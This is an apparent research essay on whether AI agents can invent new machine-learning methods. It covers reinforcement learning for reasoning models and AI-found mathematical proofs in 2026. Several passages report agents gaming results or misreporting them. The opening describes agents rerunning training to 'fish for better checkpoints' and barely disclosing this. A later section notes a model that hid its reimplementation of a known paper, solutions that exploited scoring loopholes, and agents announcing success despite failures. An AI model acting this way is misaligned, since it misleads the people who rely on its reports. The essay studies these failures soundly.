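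Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although its write-up implied that it had. When the two agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. Both recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model. It mentioned these reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

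If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which is more than Sol's gain. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and barely mentioned the existing work they built on. A person would have to check everything before using any of it, which removes part of the benefit of automating research.

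The budget allowed a fair number of attempts, but not a massive search. Each of the SDPO paper's runs on science and tool use took about six hours on four chips, or 24 GPU-hours. At that rate, 3,000 GPU-hours would cover about 125 runs, enough to test 40 ideas three times each.

InnovationEval has so far used only this one task, so the result could depend on something peculiar to SDPO. The comparison is also unfair to the agents, because Epoch picked a human project that had succeeded, and many human attempts to invent a training method fail. A fairer comparison would give several teams of researchers the same instructions and budget, and count their failures too.

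### When the models knew the answer

Before Epoch finished its write-up, developers released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models no longer had to think of the idea, but they still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up. Fable 5 also fell short of the original score, even when given the text of the paper.

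So the agents had trouble both coming up with a good idea and implementing one. But SDPO may be hard to reproduce, even for people working from the paper. Hübotter and colleagues needed two adjustments to keep training stable, one of which stops the teacher from changing too quickly.

Poor execution wastes time in a brute-force search, and it can also lead an agent to reject good ideas. Fable 5.1 had an idea that works, tested it badly and discarded it. If an agent's experiments make good ideas look bad, generating more ideas helps much less, because the agent will also discard some of the best ones.

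### Adapting and inventing

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for original methods across a much wider set of problems. It tested seven models on 36 tasks, such as speeding up code for AI chips or improving a small model, with three runs per task and two to 12 hours per run.

Repeated attempts made a large difference to the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest model's average score was 0.237 higher than the weakest model's. When Li and colleagues counted only the best of each model's three runs, the gap was 0.122. A weaker model can therefore close much of the gap on tasks like these with a few extra tries.

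They then examined the best solution from each set of three runs, 252 solutions in all. The largest group, 44%, added several established techniques to a standard approach. Only three solutions (1.2%) were novel. Another 16 exploited a loophole in the scoring. The three novel solutions came from three different models, none of which was the highest-scoring model, and each used familiar components in an unexpected way. One predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the objects in it were moving.

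These figures probably understate how often agents have new ideas. Li and colleagues picked solutions by score, so they would have missed an original method that did worse than a standard one. A language model also sorted the solutions first, and people checked only those it marked as novel.

Brute force could still produce a novel method at a rate of 1.2%. If every solution had that chance of being novel, a hundred of them would include at least one novel method about 70% of the time. That method would be hard to identify, because solutions that exploited a loophole were five times as common as novel ones and may score just as well. In this study, people had to read the candidates to confirm which were new.

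Agents also publish few new methods when they choose their own experiments. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents. The people supplied topics, hardware and budgets, and the agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Two language models compared 202 of the studies with similar human papers, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' work scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty.

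The novelty gap is small, and the judges were not very reliable. They worked from the text alone, and all 21 text-only judges tested in the same study failed a simple check using text with the words scrambled. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

A closer comparison covered continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 125 agent studies, 20% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 90% of 166 human papers. 11% of the agent studies proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers. Most of the agent studies only diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves.

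Some of this difference comes from selection. The human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which favour new methods that work, whereas the agents got equal credit for negative results. A sample of everything human researchers tried would look less impressive. But selection doesn't explain why the agents so rarely got from a diagnosis to a solution.

A thousand agents may be only as useful as a far smaller number working independently. The study also found that when agents could see one another's scores, they crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Many of them also ran on the same family of models and shared its blind spots.

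### Early gains and a plateau

Roberta Raileanu, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, thinks this is a general pattern. In a 2026 talk summarised in Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), she argued that agents improve early on an open problem and then stall, while human experts keep improving. Agents are good at varying and combining known methods, but worse at exploring unfamiliar ones.

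Agents' early lead over people can be large. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that make a model less prone to faults such as deception. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, and also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had not used. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. But the human researchers had at most eight hours each, and the agents could search the literature for methods to adapt. The result fits METR's finding that agents do better against people on small budgets than on large ones.

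*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes how the later stall happens. Agents began with varied ideas, narrowed their search once something worked, and ended up trying every combination of settings and averaging several models. They were also poor judges of what was new. Claude Code, for example, repeatedly treated a standard way of lowering the learning rate during training as a creative breakthrough.

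Raileanu blames the goal of the search. A program that always keeps the best-scoring attempt is like a climber who only walks uphill, and so can only reach the top of the hill where they started. She gives the example of the computer, which nobody in the 1800s could have built by improving the abacus. It needed the vacuum tube, which people invented to amplify radio signals, and a search that scored inventions by how well they calculated would have discarded the tube.

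Raileanu proposes rewarding agents for novelty and variety as well as performance, and training them on a huge range of research tasks so that they get better at discovery. Early results from training on more varied tasks are encouraging, with agents improving on tasks they had not seen. Rewarding novelty and variety is harder because nobody has a good measure of how promising an unfinished idea is. Her stopgap is to have a language model judge what people would find interesting.

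Novelty alone is probably the wrong target. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) measured how far solutions to machine learning competitions departed from the usual human ones. Human medalists with more original solutions tended to win better medals. GPT-5's solutions were more original than the medalists' and grew more original as it worked, but this originality did not improve their performance. GPT-5 could generate unusual ideas but could not tell which ones were good.

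The plateau may also move as models get better, since Fable 5 kept finding improvements in Prime Intellect's version of the speedrun well after its first day.

### Faster models and bigger budgets

People who expect agents to start inventing soon can reply that these tests go out of date quickly. Owen and Bye agree that progress has been "exceptionally fast" and say that recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also conclude from METR's evaluations that progress is fast, and they find that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

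But a model can get better at research tasks in general without getting better at invention. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal index of how well models can help improve AI rose from 41.7% for GPT-5.5 to 57.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The index covers work such as debugging, speeding up code and running experiments, but OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks or the formula. Sol is the same model that achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

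Engineering seems to have improved faster than judgement. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had models from 2025 attempt four research projects, and three failed while the agents were implementing or evaluating their ideas. The agents replaced difficult designs with simpler, familiar ones and announced success despite obvious failures. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes a later test in which newer agents did all the engineering without help. They had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' own authors reviewed the results and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents had proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents had quickly abandoned those directions on the basis of poor data. This evidence is tentative because the test covered only two papers and the reviewers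 knew that an AI had written the answers.

The other reply is that the budgets were tiny. A company with 100,000 chips could use up InnovationEval's 3,000 GPU-hours in under two minutes. OpenRSI, a project building larger tests, plans tasks that use about 18,000 to 21,000 GPU-hours per run. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher on the FrontierML benchmark with larger budgets.

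In some tests, though, money was not the main constraint. The agents working on the two unpublished papers stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, despite instructions to use it. One of the SDPO paper's runs on science questions would have used less than 1% of InnovationEval's budget, so an agent that thought of the idea could have afforded to test it many times.

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly studied the effect of extra resources. In each of the benchmark's 140 tasks, agents try to improve one part of a machine learning system, such as the rule for updating its weights. They can change only that part, so they can't raise their score by using a larger model or altering the test. A new method must also work in at least three settings. The best human method scores 0.5 in each setting, and a method's final score is the geometric mean across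 settings, which is lower when results are uneven. For example, a method that scores 0.8 in two settings and 0.1 in the third gets 0.4, below the human method.

The agents were much better at tuning than at inventing methods that passed this test. Lyu and colleagues found that more search, computation or background information was not enough on its own, because the agents also needed to plan good experiments and interpret the results. But the tasks were small, averaging about five GPU-hours each, and the models were older than those in InnovationEval. The finding may not hold for a stronger model with thousands of times as much computation.

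*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to that scale. Ten thousand agents are looking for better ways to train language models, working in laboratories that compete for grants of computing power. One laboratory has reported a method that reaches the same quality with about 30% less computation. That would be a substantial advance, but the laboratories that tested the method disagree about whether it works.

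## Reasoning models: a faster rise in capability from trial and error

Agents have invented few new training methods so far, but one that people invented, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, is itself a search by trial and error. The problems include mathematics problems with a known solution and programming tasks with a set of tests. Developers use this method to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. AI capabilities have risen faster since then, but researchers disagree about whether the training teaches models anything new.

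### Search inside training

Training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and a method such as GRPO adjusts the model to make the correct solutions more likely. The adjusted model makes the next round of attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems. Over 450 steps, each with eight attempts at 128 problems, the model made about 460,000 attempts, or 230 per problem. The share of these problems that it solved on a single attempt rose from 9.9% to 42.5%. Unlike a program search, which returns its best program, this search returns a changed model. That model also does better on problems it has never attempted,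 and people can use it without a checker.

How much the training helps with a problem depends on how often the base model already solves it. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, write the goal of training as a high score minus an optional penalty for drifting away from the base model. The model that best meets this goal multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every problem:

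new odds = e^β × old odds,

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. If the factor is 20, a success rate of 10% rises to 69% and one of 0.1% rises to 2%, but a rate of zero stays at zero.

Real training is worse than this at reinforcing rare successes, because the model learns only from the attempts it makes. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 99% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the model learns nothing from them.

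### A jump and a steeper trend

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The top score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI did not separate reasoning models from other models. It fitted two joined lines to the record scores up to December 2025 and found that progress sped up by about 90% in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The first reasoning models came out five months later, after even the latest date in the 90% interval, August 2024. The method may explain this mismatch, because two lines that have to meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so the fitted line bends before the jump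 instead. Extended backward, the separate trends for the two kinds of model would cross in early February 2024, before any company had released a reasoning model.

The separate trends show both a jump and a steeper slope. In September 2024, the trend for reasoning models started almost 5 points above the old trend, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026, it was about 18 points above where the old trend would have been, so most of the difference came from the steeper slope.

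o1-mini, one of the first releases, scored 136.6. This was just inside the range that the older trend allows for the next model, so it did not look like a clear break. The full version of o1, released three months later, scored 142.7, more than 8 points above the trend and well outside the range.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later scores on four measures of AI capability. On three of them, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, though some steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well. These three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

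Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole rise, because developers also began letting models use much more computation to answer each question. Comparing two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek partly isolates its effect. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and R1, which builds on the same base model, came out less than a month later. By Epoch's estimates, R1 took about 18% more training compute and scored 6.6 points higher, roughly a year's progress at the old rate. Some of that gain comes from R1's longer answers.

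### What the base model could already do

To find out whether training adds new abilities, Yue and colleagues gave the base models many more chances. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Problems | One attempt, before training | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before training | 256 attempts, after |
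|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New, from the same collection | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| MATH500, an easier benchmark | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

With enough attempts, the base model solved slightly more problems than the trained one. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models and on programming and image-based problems. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others.

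Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read its solutions to the hardest competition problems, and in five of six clear cases they found at least one valid argument. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes the model more likely to produce solutions the base model can already find, but loses some of the rarer ones. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's written solutions did learn to solve a wider range of problems.

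Higher reliability can still amount to a new ability in practice. Suppose a task consists of ten problems like those in MATH500, and a model must get all ten right without a checker. If successes are independent, a model with the base model's success rate would complete the task about once in 42,000 attempts, and one with the trained model's rate about once in 15. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training produces new abilities this way, by making a model reliable at the parts of a task. *Composition-RL* (2026) supports this with a test on problems made of three linked parts. A model trained on ordinary problems solved 40% of them, and one whose training included two-part problems solved 69%.

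### Solutions the base model did not reach

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, an Nvidia method that continues the training for much longer. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's developers showed that a model trained this way could solve puzzles the base model could not.

Wu and colleagues retested ProRL with at least 1,024 attempts on each of about 3,400 questions. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model did solve. Some of these gains and losses are luck, because a model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row, but luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL got 96% right on one attempt and the base model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.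 On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts shown.

ProRL's successor, *BroRL* (2025), makes more attempts per problem. With 16 attempts per problem, further training lowered one of the model's scores from 62.1 to 61.5. With 512, the score rose only a little, to 62.8, in slightly less time.

Sun and colleagues have better evidence that training can give a model abilities its base model lacks. They invented a programming language for puzzles in which a factory sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, so the model could not have seen the solutions before. Qwen3-4B made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none. Ordinary training also failed, because the model never got a correct solution to learn from.

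The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps before progress stalled with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to all-or-nothing scoring, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Even after 12,800 failures, the base model's true success rate could still have been as high as one in 4,000, so this does not prove that the solutions were impossible for it. But training made it routine for the model to find solutions that had been practically unreachable, and the pass-or-fail score gave almost no warning of the jump. People also made the jump possible by changing how the programs were scored.

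Solutions that need a new strategy are harder to find. Models in Sun and colleagues' study learned to solve harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of them, but usually failed when a problem required an unfamiliar approach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, where accuracy on such problems stayed near zero after training.

### The dispute in 2026

The more recent studies explain why both sides could find support. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training can make a model stop solving problems that the base model solves only rarely, because a few attempts often include no correct solution. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows that a falling average can hide new successes. Some problems that the base model had failed to solve became solvable during training. A few of these would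 probably have been solved on a second test even without training. But a model trained only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts beat the base model on difficult benchmarks when both had 256 attempts at each problem.

This supports concentrating attempts on the problems the model solves least often, as long as it sometimes solves them. For problems it never solves, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training needs outside help, such as a sequence of problems that leads up to them.

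Training on multi-step tasks may also add more. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent trained to search for information that did better in two attempts than its base model did in 16. But 16 attempts are too few to settle the question, since the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the token choices that account for the improvement. Training had raised a small model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, alone recovered 35% of the gain.

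These results suggest that the base model had most of the necessary knowledge but often made wrong choices while solving problems. Making its most likely answers even more likely did not help on these problems, so the training had also improved its choices. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise finds that training changes what a model writes without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The improvement can also be fragile. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), models learned the intended strategy for familiar problems but fell back on a worse one when the problems became harder and less familiar.

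Part of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says that training expands a model's capabilities if the trained model can solve a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. But Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts the base model would eventually write any solution. The useful comparison therefore limits both models to a practical number of attempts.

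At realistic budgets, ordinary training mostly helps a model do reliably what it already did occasionally, while better-designed training can sometimes help it find solutions that the base model never produced in testing. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on the leading companies' models because those companies rarely release the base versions.

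### A simple recipe that needed strong models

Researchers had described the basic method of training a model on its own scored attempts by 1992, and a popular modern version appeared in 2017. DeepSeek showed with R1 that a developer could apply the method directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples. The choice of version seems to matter little. When Yue and colleagues compared six, the trained models solved between 24% and 31% of the training problems with one attempt at each, while the base model solved 67% when given 256 attempts at each.

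Rivals caught up quickly. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview, and Google released a reasoning model the next day. Anthropic followed in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. R1 scored only 3 points lower than o1 on Epoch's index. Epoch suggests that a rival's success encourages other companies to pursue the same idea. They also avoid some of the cost of finding out which ideas work.

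The method depended on a strong base model. A program can learn Go from random moves because every game has a winner, but random text almost never solves a mathematics problem. Yue and colleagues argue that a language model trained from scratch with reinforcement learning would almost never receive a reward. At its initial success rate of 9.9%, Qwen2.5-7B would have produced about 45,000 correct solutions in 460,000 attempts, while a model with a success rate of 0.01% would have produced 46.

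This is another way for gradual progress to have a sudden result. Base models improved for years until they succeeded often enough for trial and error to work. A fairly simple training method could then produce a large gain. The method relies on computation more than on human examples, as Sutton recommended in *The Bitter Lesson*, but someone still had to see that the models were ready for it.

### Large ideas and small ones

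Epoch describes reasoning models as a much bigger gain in efficiency than most other innovations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) looks at an earlier large gain, the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for text. It measures efficiency by how much computation each design needs to reach the same training loss.

To reach a fairly high loss, which takes little computation, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a lower loss, it needed 29 times as much, and the study estimates a factor of about 77 at the amounts of computation used in 2017. Matching the factor of 29 would take about 35 separate improvements of 10% each, and matching the factor of 77 would take about 46.

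Other improvements made about the same difference at every scale tested. These included the choice between two common optimizers, Adam and SGD, and the refinements that separate a modern transformer from an older one. Progress in language models therefore came from many small ideas and at least one very large one. This supports Yudkowsky's view of insight more than the NanoGPT speedrun does, because the speedrun's contestants started with the largest idea, the transformer, already in place.

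Small experiments can also underestimate ideas whose value grows with scale. The transformer, with its factor of 7.9, would still have stood out in a small test, but reinforcement learning for reasoning might not have. Wu and colleagues doubt that current methods could produce advanced reasoning in a model as weak as GPT-2, so a developer who tried the idea in 2019 might reasonably have given up on it.

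## The mathematical proofs of 2026: search, insight or both?

Reasoning models learned from problems with known answers, but in 2026 their successors began solving open problems in mathematics. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. In December, Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem and Google DeepMind proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture.

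### Proof checkers as evaluators

Mathematics suits search because a computer can check proofs almost perfectly and with little computation. A proof is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a person or a model writes out every step, and a small program called a kernel accepts or rejects the proof. A theorem whose proof passes the kernel almost certainly follows from its assumptions, whereas a drug candidate that does well in the laboratory can still fail in patients.

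Proof checkers matter most when a search fails often. For its October release, OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 results. Suppose those results are all correct, every failure ended in a convincing but wrong proof, and human referees missed the error one time in ten. The referees would have accepted about 360 wrong proofs, nearly as many as the correct ones. A proof checker would remove almost all of the wrong ones, using some computing time.

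The invariant subspace problem shows the value of such a check. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that in a space with finitely many dimensions and complex coordinates, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. A Hilbert space has lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear transformation there maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero, into itself. In 2023, two mathematicians separately posted papers arguing that this is true, but an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude built a counterexample.

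*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes rebuilding the Lean proof on a PC and running it through three different checkers, all of which accepted it. The auditors also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and the altered proof failed, as it should.

A checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one people wanted. Yang–Mills theory, which 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) traces to 1954, describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had long calculated with it without a proof that the quantum version is well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, held back OpenAI's proof while they examined it, and released it in November. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*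 (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

So people still have to read the statement, even if they never read the proof. The statement can be quick to read. For example, the formal statement of another October result, about the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines and uses standard definitions.

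The checker may also play no part in the search. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that, for ten results OpenAI published in August, the model wrote the Lean versions after it had found the arguments. A model working this way has to judge for itself which lines of argument are promising, and the checker only filters the finished arguments.

### Counting the failures

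Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns a colouring puzzle. Every node in a network must get one of k colours, and each link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. In some networks, some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules, and in others no colouring satisfies even 1%. The conjecture is that telling these two kinds of network apart is NP-hard when k is large enough, and that the same is true for any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0. NP-hard means that a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others that seem intractable.

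The conjecture matters because it has consequences for other problems, such as Max Cut, which asks how to split a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known fast method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. OpenAI's proof means that guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

OpenAI told Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate that this is 1 to 20 million tokens, at a cost of $100 to $1,000. They say this rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents used before.

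A single run can still contain a lot of searching, because a reasoning model tries and drops ideas as it writes. If trying an idea takes 10,000 tokens, the model could try between 100 and 2,000 ideas in an average run. FunSearch drew about a million samples for the cap set problem. On these figures, the typical October result took a moderate number of very good attempts. Individual results may differ greatly from the average, though. OpenAI says that its zeta function result did not come from the standard procedure, and the Unique Games proof may also have taken far more than three hours.

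These costs leave out the problems that the model failed to solve. OpenAI said in its August announcement that the tokens needed to find its ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that it had tried about 500 problems in total, which would be a success rate of 2%. If that is right, and each failure cost as much as a success, the true cost per solution was fifty times what OpenAI's figure implied.

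For October, OpenAI did publish the number of problems, and 372 results from 4,000 problems is a success rate of about 9%. But the rate depends on what counts as a success. OpenAI regards 63% of the results as full solutions, which lowers the rate to 6%. Only 42% had a complete Lean proof by 10 October, which lowers it to 4%. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. If the failures took as long as the successes, each of the 372 results required about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or between $1,100 and $11,000, which is still very cheap for problems of this kind.

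The rate also depends on which problems a company chooses. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45%. A lower rate could be the greater achievement if the list is harder, and the problems solved in October were not only easy ones. They include 90 of the 500 problems that an AI-made ranking places highest, a rate of 18%, which is about twice the rate for the whole list.

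The 9% also doesn't show how much additional attempts would help. If the model had the same 9.3% chance of solving each problem in each run, it would solve about 62% of them in ten runs. If it could always solve the 372 and never the rest, ten runs would solve no more problems than one run. Repeating the runs on the unsolved problems would show which case is closer to the truth.

A better test fixes the problems in advance, so that failures are as visible as successes. First Proof does this with ten research problems whose authors had already solved them. In February, OpenAI ran a model on all ten and released its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). With only ten problems, however, a model that solved five could have a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

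It is unclear how many failed attempts preceded the Yang–Mills and invariant subspace proofs. The Yang–Mills committee reported on correctness and credit, and Go Check Yourself audited a finished proof.

### Are there new ideas in the proofs?

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, includes the messages she sent on the night OpenAI released its proof. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing down an answer with enough redundancy that a test can catch most errors by reading only a few symbols. Earlier researchers had relied on codes such as the "long code" and the "short code", but OpenAI's model used neither and built its own recursively.

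This was a first reaction, but from someone well placed to recognise a familiar idea. A new code that succeeds where the known ones had not is an insight by the definition used here, because it opens a new set of possible proofs. Moshkovitz also suspected that a different code might give a more natural proof. Human researchers were making progress too. Three of them rushed out a milestone result after hearing rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026).

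Another October paper avoids an obstacle that had stopped everyone else. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with integer coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof doesn't need such a definition. The proof is only as secure as two other new results from the same release, but its change of approach is much closer to insight than to trying more cases.

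The zeta function result is harder to classify as search or insight. Certain zeros of this function govern how evenly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. OpenAI's model proved that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Earlier work had excluded them only from a sliver at each edge that keeps narrowing along the strip. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Yet the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving so strong a result without also proving the full hypothesis. Combining known methods can evidently take mathematics well beyond what experts expect.

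The Yang–Mills proof relies more on earlier human work than it first appeared to. Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI had not properly credited the work on which the proof's construction is based. This is unfair to the people who did that work, and it makes the model's contribution harder to judge, because readers who don't know the earlier papers may mistake a borrowed idea for a new one. The written proof is 1,147 pages long (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), so much of the model's contribution may have been taking a known approach further than people had.

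Later First Proof results also showed this kind of stamina. Scientific American reports that models were especially good at finding obscure references and trying well-worn techniques on new problems. One model completed a proof using a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue.

People can also supply the direction. The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how far unique factorisation into primes fails in larger number systems. Radar Digital reported in December 2026 that a team of agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 proved one case of the conjecture, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Good guidance is a form of research taste, and it can make every agent's attempts more likely to succeed. Such a success is therefore weaker evidence of what agents can do alone than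 a result from a single prompt.

The length of a proof gives a rough clue to how much of it is idea and how much is labour. Anthropic's paper on invariant subspaces is only five pages long. Its counterexample combines many small blocks that each shift vectors along, and within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had published a step-by-step explanation. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that it takes up more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at ten pages an hour, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take more than twelve years. The proof may contain major new ideas, but a proof can also be long because its subject needs many cases or because nobody has yet found a shorter version.

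### Can a search produce an insight?

Whether a result contains an insight is a separate question from how it was found. A person trying random codes on a bicycle lock may hear a dial click. What they learn from the click is an insight, even though they found it by brute force, because it makes every later lock of that kind easier to open.

We can test a proof for insight in the same way, by asking whether it helps with other problems. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By August, OpenAI had listed five papers by other researchers that followed from this work. One shows that the sum-product conjecture, about adding and multiplying sets of numbers, is false for real numbers. Another concerns how long it takes a computer to find the two points in a set that are furthest apart. An idea that helps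 with several other problems meets the definition of an insight, however the model found it.

It is harder to show that search was responsible. OpenAI released only summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the October results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model tried hundreds of ideas or went almost straight to the right one. Like the models in program searches, it also started from extensive human knowledge, so these proofs are no evidence that blind search can produce insights. But mathematicians also learn from their predecessors and discard most of what they try, and nobody concludes that their discoveries lack insight. Search can produce an insight if the attempts are well enough informed to include one and the evaluator recognises that it works.

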